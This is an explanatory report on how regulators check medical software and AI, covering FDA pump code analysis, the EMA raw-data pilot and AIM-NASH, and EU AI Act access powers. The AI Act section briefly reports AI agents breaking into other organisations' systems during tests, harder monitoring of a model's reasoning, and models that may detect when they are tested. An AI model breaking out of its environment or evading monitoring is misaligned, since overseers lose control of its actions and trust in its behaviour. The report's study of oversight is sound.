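*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) uses the records of about 1,300 devices to see whether their characteristics predict recalls, a question that is easier to answer with such data. A hospital choosing between two products can use a good prediction without knowing what causes recalls. The FDA needs to know the cause to decide whether requiring more trials would make devices safer. It could learn more by comparing similar devices with similar sales, or by tracking recalls before and after a rule change.

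### Reading the code of infusion pumps

FDA has experimented with looking at code itself. Infusion pumps deliver drugs and nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate, and software controls many of them. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events, including deaths, involving pumps from 2005 to 2009. Companies recalled pumps 87 times in those years, and 14 of the recalls were in the most serious class.

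Some of the problems were software defects. Alarms failed to sound, or sounded when nothing was wrong. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could have programmed 100. The FDA had dealt with such failures mostly case by case, and concluded that this was not working because the same problems kept coming back.

In April 2010 the FDA wrote to all pump makers, offering a voluntary analysis of their code before they submitted a new or modified pump for review. The agency's software laboratory already had some experience, mostly from investigating devices that had failed. BioSpace's *Using Static Analysis To Evaluate Software In Medical Devices* describes the agency's researchers using static analysis to look for flaws in a device under review.

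Static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it. They trace the paths the program could take and look for patterns that suggest an error. A typical example is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it and may overwrite data that another part of the program needs. Testers can easily miss such an error because it may appear only under rare conditions. Pump software can have more than 100,000 lines, and static analysis makes it practical to check all of them for certain kinds of error.

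FDA explained on its website why it wanted to do this. Its reviews had concentrated on how makers developed their software and on tests of the finished system. But examining the development process gives "only indirect insight" into the quality of the result, and comprehensive tests were beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. The website describes the kinds of error that static analysis can find but not how many the laboratory found in pumps, so outsiders cannot tell how much the analysis added to ordinary testing.

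Code analysis did not become routine in FDA's reviews. FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), instead centres on a "safety assurance case", a structured argument by the maker that its pump is safe, with evidence for each step. Commercial tools for static analysis had become widely available, and makers were increasingly using them. An earlier trade-press report, The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Software Forensics Lab*, had described FDA's hope that manufacturers would eventually pay for this work themselves. The 2023 software guidance mentions code inspections as a way for makers to verify their software. FDA thus usually sees evidence about the maker's process, showing that somebody checked the code, rather than the code itself.

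Static analysis may matter less for AI devices than it did for pumps. The program that runs a neural network can be short and free of errors while the weights produce bad decisions. If a model has learned to associate rulers with melanoma, static analysis will not find a bug. The FDA has a better chance of catching that problem from the description of the training data, or from a test on images without rulers.

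### Rejection letters and press releases

Outsiders can rarely measure how far a company's public account departs from the confidential file, because they can't see the file. FDA staff can see it, and in 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency published such a comparison for drugs, not devices, in the medical journal *BMJ*. When FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The researchers split 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements and looked for each statement in the company's press release.

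The press releases contained 93 of the 687 statements (14%). Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and their press releases for another 13 matched nothing in the letter. The companies disclosed 52 of the 341 statements about safety or efficacy (15%).

Some of these omissions are harmless, since a letter can include minor labelling points that no investor or patient would miss, but others are serious. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and 19 of the companies disclosed this. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the press releases mentioned it.

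The researchers measured omissions, not false statements. A reader could have verified every sentence in these press releases and still not have learned why FDA refused the drug. Public summaries of devices are probably more faithful, because FDA holds the file and can object to a summary that contradicts it, but a summary can leave out bad news without contradicting the file.

In July 2025 FDA published more than 200 of these letters, with trade secrets removed. They concerned drugs and biological products it had since approved, so most of the problems were already in the past. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. A company that knows FDA will publish the letter has much less reason to leave out FDA's main objection. Repeating the 2015 comparison on letters from after September 2025 would show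 whether companies have changed what they write.

### Why the arrangement suits narrow devices

The FDA can reach a reasonable decision about a device like IDx-DR without seeing its code, largely because the device takes only one kind of photograph as input and gives one of a few results. A trial with several hundred patients can cover most of the cases it will be used on, and the reading centre could establish who had the disease without relying on the maker's software. Nobody could check the likelihood ratios from DNA software in this way, because there was no correct ratio to compare them with.

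FDA also had to establish only that any flaws in IDx-DR did not push its error rate too high in patients like those in the trial, not that the model had no hidden flaws. FDA knew that IDx-DR had missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, and it could weigh that against the benefit of screening people who might otherwise not see an eye doctor.

The FDA's power to refuse a device makes the file more credible. A maker that does not supply its test results cannot sell its product, whereas the Austrian credit agency that ignored a court's repeated requests stayed in business. Lying to a federal agency is also a crime, which discourages makers from inventing results.

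The FDA can inspect a manufacturer and compare the company's records with its submission, but the agency generally does not assess compliance with its quality rules as part of a 510(k) review. So in 2010 it had to announce that it might withhold clearance for pumps until it had inspected the factory. Many AI devices therefore go on sale based on submitted documents, and an inspection may come later.

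Oversight is weakest after clearance. A hospital may buy new scanners, or its patients may change, and the model's accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The FDA encourages makers to monitor accuracy but generally does not require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices.

This approach is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. A program that answers patients' questions in free text has no short list of possible outputs, and experts may disagree about which answers are correct. A maker can still state a narrow intended use, but patients can ask about anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA 2026). According to Taylor, the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the year starting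 October 2026.

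## The European Medicines Agency's use of reports, raw data and inspections

For new drugs, though not for most AI devices, the FDA receives each patient's data and reruns the company's analysis. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has mostly relied on companies' written reports. Since 2022 it has been trying out the FDA's approach, and it can also ask national inspectors to visit trial sites.

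### Reading a result and recalculating it

For each trial, a company sends the EMA a clinical study report, which explains the trial's methods and analysis and gives the results in tables. According to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, companies usually submit aggregated data in a format that reviewers cannot directly break down or analyse further. The FDA requires electronic data sets with separate records for each patient, which its statisticians load into their own software. The EMA can legally request the same data but does not routinely do so. According to Citeline's *EMA Takes A Dive Into Patient-Level Data*, it requested them for Yescarta, a cell therapy for blood cancers.

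An invented example shows the difference. In a trial, 200 people take a new drug and 200 take a placebo. The company reports that 63 of the 180 people who finished the drug improved (35%), compared with 49 of the 195 who finished the placebo (25%). If the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold.

A careful reader will notice that 20 people dropped out of the drug group and only 5 out of the placebo group. Counting all 25 as failures changes the rates to 31.5% and 24.5%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. The reader can find this problem from the report alone but can't resolve it, because the right answer depends on why those 25 people left and how they were doing at the time. A reviewer with the patient-level data can look up each person's last measurements and try several reasonable assumptions,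 while one with only the report has to ask the company to do this and trust its calculation.

### The raw-data pilot

In 2020 a joint task force of the EMA and the national medicines agencies recommended that regulators learn to analyse large data sets, including data on individual patients. The European Commission later proposed a reform of EU medicines law under which companies would submit such data with every application for a new medicine. The EMA needed to know whether the data would be worth having and whether regulators could handle them.

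The European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced a voluntary raw data pilot for companies in July 2022. EMA's *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022) defines raw data as individual patient data in a structured electronic format, ready for reanalysis. The pilot began that September with a target of about ten applications. It had covered five by December 2023 and thirteen by December 2025.

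EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* gives the interim results. In a survey of participants, 83% saw a benefit in having the data when an application arrived. They said that deeper analysis had revealed things "not apparent in summarised data", and that reviewers could answer some of their own questions without going back to the company. Of those asked about choosing trial sites to inspect, 93% thought the data could help.

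The interim report gives no examples of what reviewers found and does not state how many people answered the survey. It therefore shows that participants liked having the data, but not that the data changed any decision. It also gives no figures for how long the work took. The EMA reported only that it had no evidence that the extra tasks impaired assessments, and that regulators needed more people with skills in statistical programming and related fields.

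The pilot could understate or overstate the benefit of raw data. A company that doubts its own data is unlikely to volunteer them, so routine submission might reveal more problems than the pilot did. But people who have spent months on a project may be inclined to rate it highly. The EMA could measure the benefit more directly by giving the same application to two teams, only one of which has the data, and comparing the problems they find.

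The EMA decided to extend its clinical study data pilot. The interim report recommends considering simple analyses for every application and deeper ones where the product is complex or its benefits may not outweigh its risks. In EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026), the heads of the group that oversees this work called the pilot successful and said it would help regulators implement the new law. Psarelli's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) estimated that the law would come into force in 2028 or later.

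### GVK Biosciences

A recalculated result is only as reliable as the data behind it. The EMA had learned this from the case of GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that ran studies in Hyderabad for makers of generic medicines.

The maker of a generic medicine does not repeat the original medicine's large trials. It usually gives both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times and measures the drug in their blood. It then calculates the ratio of the generic to the original for the total amount absorbed and for the peak level. Regulators normally accept the generic if the 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies between 80% and 125%. The studies also include health checks, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

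GVK's studies had appeared sound enough for regulators across Europe to authorise medicines based on them. In May 2014, inspectors from ANSM, the French medicines agency, visited the site. They examined nine studies and found falsified ECGs in all of them, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015). ECGs that should have come from several volunteers appeared to come from one person. The studies dated from 2008 to 2013, and ANSM alleged that at least ten employees had been involved.

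ECGs are not part of the calculation that compares a generic with the original, so a reviewer who had received all the blood measurements and recalculated the ratios would have got the same answer as the company. The false claim was a process claim about which volunteer an ECG came from. To test such a claim, somebody has to go to the site, look at the original records and question the staff. The same is true of claims that the volunteers existed and swallowed the tablets. Patient-level data can raise a suspicion, for instance if the same values keep recurring, but only an inspection can confirm it. This is one reason the EMA's pilot also uses the data to choose which sites to inspect.

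The EMA then had to decide how far to generalise from nine studies. If the inspectors had chosen them at random, finding falsification in all nine would show with 95% confidence that it affected more than 70% of the site's studies. The inspectors may not have chosen at random, but the number of employees involved and the length of time the falsification continued also suggested a wider problem.

In January 2015 the EMA reported that it had reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines studied at the GVK Biosciences site. Over 300 had enough data from other sources to stay on the market. *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues* (Mezher, 2015) reports that the agency recommended suspending the rest, more than 700 products, except where patients had no good alternative. Companies asked the EMA to re-examine seven medicines, and it removed one, a 5 mg tablet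 called Bivolet, from the list. It confirmed its recommendation for the others on 21 May 2015. *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2015) reports that makers of critically important medicines had 12 months to supply new data.

Hundreds of these medicines were suspended because of faked health checks, although the EMA found no evidence that any had harmed patients or failed to work, and many were probably fine. Staff at the site had faked one kind of record for years, so they could have faked others, and nobody could tell which results were genuine. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, meaning that a favourable study from the site was almost as likely for a bad generic as for a good one. The makers could also repeat a study on a few dozen volunteers much more easily than regulators could establish what had happened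 in Hyderabad.

### Publication and the 2020 rulings

The EMA lets the public read much of what its own reviewers read. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports behind new medicines after the decision on each application. The company applying removes details that could identify patients and can propose blacking out commercially confidential passages, but the EMA must approve each proposal. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and began to resume it in 2023. People can also request documents under the EU's general law on access to documents.

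Two companies tried to stop the EMA from releasing their reports in response to such requests. PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, argued that an entire clinical study report was confidential. MSD Animal Health argued the same about toxicology reports for a flea and tick treatment. The EMA had already agreed to black out some passages. On 22 January 2020 the CJEU rejected both appeals, in cases C-175/18 P and C-178/18 P.

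The judges held that the EMA does not have to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must identify it and explain how releasing it would harm the company's commercial interests. The risk of that harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court, had recommended a general presumption of confidentiality because the reports are valuable to competitors. Companies must show more under the Court's test than under the American one, where customary secrecy can be enough.

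Anyone can compare a press release with a published study report, which makes some omissions easy to catch. Only FDA staff could make the same comparison with the agency's rejection letters. But readers cannot recalculate the results in a study report, because the EMA left publishing individual patient data to a later phase of its policy.

### What the EMA asks about AI models

Companies increasingly use AI in drug development, for example to select patients or measure whether a treatment has worked. An error in the model can then become an error in the evidence for the drug. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) sets out what the agency may want to see when a model used in a trial could put patients at high risk or have a large effect on a regulator's decision:

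- the full model architecture
- logs from the model's development, validation and testing
- the training data
- a description of how the company processed the data

The EMA may request this material when it reviews an application or during an inspection. The list covers much more than a functional description, and more than the FDA routinely requires for AI devices. The logs record how the company built and tested the model, not what the model later did. The list does not mention weights, and the EMA's experts would need those or query access to test the exact model used in a trial.

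The reflection paper is even stricter about the late-stage trials on which approval depends. The company must freeze the model before anyone learns which patients received the drug. If it makes an unplanned change after that, the EMA will not treat the results as confirmatory evidence. This prevents a company from adjusting the model until the drug appears to work. The EMA does not accept models that continue learning during such a trial. It encourages companies to publish their models beforehand so that others can examine them.

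In 2025 the EMA and the national agencies adopted ten principles for good AI practice, drafted with the FDA. The EMA says these principles will form the basis of future guidance. They are general and do not give regulators access to anything new.

Companies can avoid the request for architecture, logs and training data by using a tool that the EMA has already "qualified", or accepted for a specific use. The EMA qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, in 2025.

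### AIM-NASH: the claim and the evidence

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a liver disease in which a build-up of fat leads to inflammation and scarring. In drug trials, pathologists examine a small sample of each patient's liver and score four features: fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), cell swelling known as ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring (0 to 4). The scores determine who can join a trial and whether the drug has worked. Pathologists often disagree about them, so trials commonly use a panel.

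AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, proposes scores from a scanned image, and one pathologist then accepts or rejects them. PathAI claimed this would be accurate and more consistent than the existing method. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) is unusually detailed for a public document about an AI system. It covers the types of neural network, the clinical trials that supplied about 6,200 training images for each of two stains, and the 76 pathologists who labelled features in them.

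The main study used 1,501 samples. Panels of expert pathologists set the reference scores. PathAI then measured how closely other pathologists matched the panels, with and without the tool, using a statistic called weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average distance between the two sets of scores) / (average distance expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the kappa is 0.65, the scores are on average 35% as far apart as chance would put them. PathAI had to show that using the tool did not lower kappa by 0.1 or more, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. The results were:

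| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Pathologist alone | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.636 |

The tool passed on all four features. It clearly improved agreement on inflammation and ballooning, the two that pathologists find hardest, and made almost no difference on the other two.

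The last column casts doubt on one of the main safeguards, a pathologist's review of every score. AIM-NASH did almost as well without the review, except for a small difference on scarring. One reason is that pathologists normally accept a score that differs from their own by one point and reject it only if it differs by two. On the ballooning scale, which runs from 0 to 2, one point is half the range. Pathologists disagreed with the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, but by two points in fewer than 2%. Pathologists can still catch unusable samples and signs of other diseases, a benefit these figures do not measure.

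### What the EMA's reviewers found by asking

The EMA's reviewers sent PathAI two lists of questions, and several of the answers were less favourable to the tool. The reviewers pointed out that PathAI had compared the tool with single pathologists, although in a trial one pathologist using AIM-NASH would replace a panel. PathAI then compared the assisted scores with a panel's. The assisted scores were again within the margin of 0.1, but they were slightly further from the reference than the panel's scores.

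The reviewers also objected that kappa does not show which way the errors go. In further figures, pathologists using AIM-NASH were 9.3 percentage points better at recognising patients with moderate to severe scarring (stages 2 and 3), but 8.6 points worse at excluding patients without it. Trials often recruit people with these stages, so using the tool could lead them to admit more ineligible patients. The EMA considered it debatable whether chance explained part of this pattern.

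AIM-NASH missed some of its targets. When it separated patients with little or no scarring from the rest, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in kappa was −0.129, below the allowed −0.1. Another study tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the tool has found each feature. For ballooning, the lower end of the confidence interval was 83.3%, but PathAI needed more than 85%. The EMA wrote that this study could not formally count as a success, but accepted the result because pathologists also disagree about ballooning and the overlays are only an aid.

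These decisions seem reasonable, but readers can judge them only because the EMA published the misses. The opinion also contains a discrepancy that an overseer could find by reading closely. Its summary describes the pass marks for the first internal test as "predefined", but according to a later section, PathAI had not documented them before the test. This matters little here, since PathAI set pass marks in advance for the later studies.

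The EMA also looked at how the results of past trials would have changed if AIM-NASH had done the scoring. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the pathologists' scores had shown no statistically significant effect, but AIM-NASH's scores showed one. In a trial of semaglutide, AIM-NASH's scores made the lower doses look less effective. The EMA was reassured because the changes went in both directions. With only five trials, this is modest evidence against a systematic bias. The tool also worked without a pathologist in these comparisons, and the EMA does not allow companies to use it that way.

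PathAI calculated all these results itself. The opinion contains no sign that the EMA received the weights, ran AIM-NASH on its own images or reanalysed the scores. The EMA's reviewers still learned a lot by asking for calculations that the company had not offered, but a mistake in PathAI's data could have gone unnoticed in every answer.

### Conditions and the FDA's decision

In February 2025, the EMA accepted AIM-NASH for use only in clinical trials, with one model of scanner and as an aid to a single central pathologist who reviews every score. The decision covers only the current, "locked" version. PathAI plans to monitor the tool's performance in trials, particularly on mild disease, which was rare among the samples in the validation studies. Fewer than 1% of the samples in the main study had no scarring.

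The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification when a tool changes. Instead, a company that uses AIM-NASH in a trial must report every change to the tool, however small, when it applies for drug approval, and a major change may require a new qualification. PathAI had already changed the software several times during and after validation. It classed these changes as low risk, in some cases after testing them on a limited number of slides, and the EMA agreed. Unlike the commission that oversaw New York's DNA software, the EMA has a list of the changes and can ask about them.

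As with medical devices, performance can also fall when nobody changes the software. The EMA said that science had not yet satisfactorily solved this problem, and found that PathAI's plans might not fully cover it.

The FDA qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, also as its first AI tool for drug development. It based the decision on validation studies in which pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did (FDA, 2025). This summary is more cautious than the EMA's, which found the tool superior on two features. The FDA likewise leaves the final interpretation to a pathologist, who must look at the whole image before accepting or rejecting the scores. Both agencies relied on validation studies of the same product, probably mostly the same ones, so the FDA's decision adds a second expert judgement but little independent evidence that the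 measurements are right.

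## The EU AI Act's steps from documentation to model access

Developers do not need approval to release a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the European Union. The regulator therefore cannot withhold approval until it gets more evidence, as medical device regulators usually can. Instead, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to write certain documents. The European Commission can demand further information and, if that is not enough, examine the model itself. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

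### What developers have to write

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office sees only if it asks. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, its training methods, the sources of its training data, the computing power used in training, and test results. It must also explain what the developer designed the model to optimise for. Like a purpose statement, this explanation describes what the developer wanted, which may differ from what the model learned.

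Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-source developers can skip the technical documentation but not the summary.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as including loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

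Most developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, of which the public gets at most a summary. The report explains how the developer intends the model to behave, what the developer tested and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

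The Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An expert who reads them may notice that a test was too easy or that the grading was wrong. But if a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, all five examples will look fine about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Code lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% under OpenAI's rule, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, and the company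 disclosed it, but a reader comparing two companies' scores still has to know which rule each used.

In her second example, which is harder to resolve, the same card reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An overseer can confirm this decision from the document, but not that the model's alignment is good enough to justify it.

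Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements and require them to explain each choice. This would make omissions easier to spot and companies easier to compare, but it would not establish whether the explanations were true.

### Checking a summary of training content

In the Commission's template for the public summary, developers state the rough amount of data, name the large public data sets they used, and say whether they used licensed data, customers' data or text generated by other models. If they collected web pages themselves, they name their crawler (the program that downloads the pages) and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.

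The table takes six statements from an invented summary that follows the template.

| Statement | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| "Our crawler, ExampleBot, collected web pages from January to November 2025." | Outsiders, in part | Website owners can look for ExampleBot in their server logs |
| "These are the top 10% of domains by amount of content." | Outsiders, in part | The owner of a large site that ExampleBot copied can see whether it is on the list |
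| "We trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text." | A regulator with the technical documentation | It can compare the amount of text with the computing power |
| "We licensed material from publishers." | A regulator that asks for the contracts | It can read them |
| "We did not train on customers' conversations." | Neither | The documentation can only repeat the claim, and a check requires the data |
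| "We removed illegal content before training." | Neither | A description of the filter does not show what it missed |

The third check uses the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens should therefore need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the developer reports twice as many, it may have trained on the text twice, used the rest for later stages of training, or left half the data out of the documentation. The regulator can't tell which from these figures, but it can ask the developer about each possibility.

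Website owners can catch some false summaries, but they can't confirm that a summary is true. A developer could buy scraped text from another company or run a second crawler under a different name, and neither would leave a trace of ExampleBot.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many AI developers had published only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

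A complete and accurate summary would help authors and publishers enforce their copyright, which is its main purpose, but it would be of little use for predicting how a model behaves. Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from later training, in which the developer rewards some answers and actions over others, and a list of data sources does not describe what the developer rewarded.

### The first requests for information

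Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies.

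The requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission concentrated on those that had published no training summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every developer got these questions, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some.

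All four safety topics concern process. A company can answer truthfully that it gives outside evaluators two weeks with each model, and the Commission can confirm this with the evaluators. But the Commission would learn little from the answer about what the model would do without supervision.

A company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the fine covers negligence, companies have a reason to check their answers before sending them.

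The consequences of not answering are less clear. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request misleadingly, but not for ignoring it. Euractiv describes a similar process for the AI Act, in which a second request follows and a company can be fined for ignoring that one. But the Act makes no such distinction, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request. A company with something to hide might still prefer not to answer the first request rather than answer it falsely.

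In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked to incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. One topic of the requests was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. It is unclear whether the requests were among the August letters or came later.

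The Commission has not released any answers to its requests so far, and by early December it had not announced a formal proceeding or a fine. The requests are only a preliminary step before a possible investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

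*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, who called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. It also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May. This supports Uuk's point, because an authority that relies on companies for information can ask only about events it has heard of.

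### Examining the model itself

The next step is an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then conduct an evaluation if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether a developer complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In the second case, the AI Office does not have to show that it requested documents first.

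Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send inputs to the model) and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. Under its Article 2, the Commission can ask for:

- access through an API, or internal access
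- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

This access goes well beyond what the FDA or the EMA routinely asks for. It has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot automatically demand everything on the list. The Commission must specify what it needs and set a deadline in a formal decision, and it can also set a minimum connection speed. The developer may not add technical restrictions that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

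Employee-level access could let evaluators settle questions that they cannot settle from documents. Developers often keep versions of a model that they have not trained to refuse. An evaluator could use such a version to test whether the model can do a dangerous task, without having to decide how to count refusals. An evaluator who can change the model's internal state can also look for signs that it detects a test, suppress those signs, and see whether its behaviour changes.

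The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions would learn which risks worry the Commission and could train its next model to pass. Without the logs, however, it would be harder to establish who was responsible if somebody copied the weights during an evaluation.

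The list omits training data, earlier versions saved during training, and stored records of a model's past behaviour. The Commission may still be able to get some of these, since employees have access to them and the list is not exhaustive. A developer could object that Article 92 covers access only to the model itself. The Commission could then request the material as information under Article 91, but it would rely on the developer to select it.

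There is no public report of the Commission using Article 92. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In May 2026, before the power took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to the same for its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded that from August the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed". In September he said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

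Staffing is one practical limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. They would have to examine models from several companies, each of which may release a new model every few months.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and they must keep what they see confidential. The Commission must consider whether the experts have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months, though such ties do not automatically disqualify them. This could complicate appointments, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often got it by working with the developers. For example, the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which has run joint studies with OpenAI.

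A legal dispute over testing before release could matter more than staffing. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents in the summer's incidents were being tested. Constantin reports that some lawyers say this puts such tests outside the Commission's reach. The Commission holds that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment when a product enters the market.

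Both readings have some support in the text. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial, which doesn't fit an agent that escapes very well. But a duty to assess a model's risks would make little sense if it began only on the day of release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine the released version of a model but not a more capable one that the company uses internally, where a loss of control may be more likely.

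### Source code of high-risk systems

The Act treats "high-risk" systems differently. These include AI that screens people for state benefits, rates their creditworthiness or estimates whether they will reoffend, so the category would cover many systems like those American and Austrian courts have dealt with. Some of those, possibly including Idaho's budget formula, may be too simple to count as AI under the Act. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

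Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a system's documentation and to the data sets used to train and test it, as far as they need them. They can see the source code only if they give reasons and meet two conditions. They must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and they must have exhausted the tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

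| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not named, but the Commission can request any information it needs | Full access, within what the authority needs for its work |
| Source code | If information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Only if necessary and after other checks have fallen short |
| Weights | Named in the 2026 regulation | Not named in Article 74 |
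| Rules apply from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Examining data before code is sensible for most of these systems. Idaho's budgets were unreliable because officials had built the formula on bad records. An authority with the data could have discovered this without reading the code. In Arkansas, recalculating a few people's hours would have exposed the diabetes error and given an authority a good reason to ask for the code.

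The conditions are harder to meet when nothing looks wrong. New York's laboratory had added an undocumented function to its DNA software, and the function had only a small effect on most results. An authority might have run a reasonable set of tests, found no problem and concluded that it had no grounds to look further. But the authority could at least have run its own tests before asking for the code, which would have put it in a better position than the defendant in California who had to explain why he needed code he had never seen.

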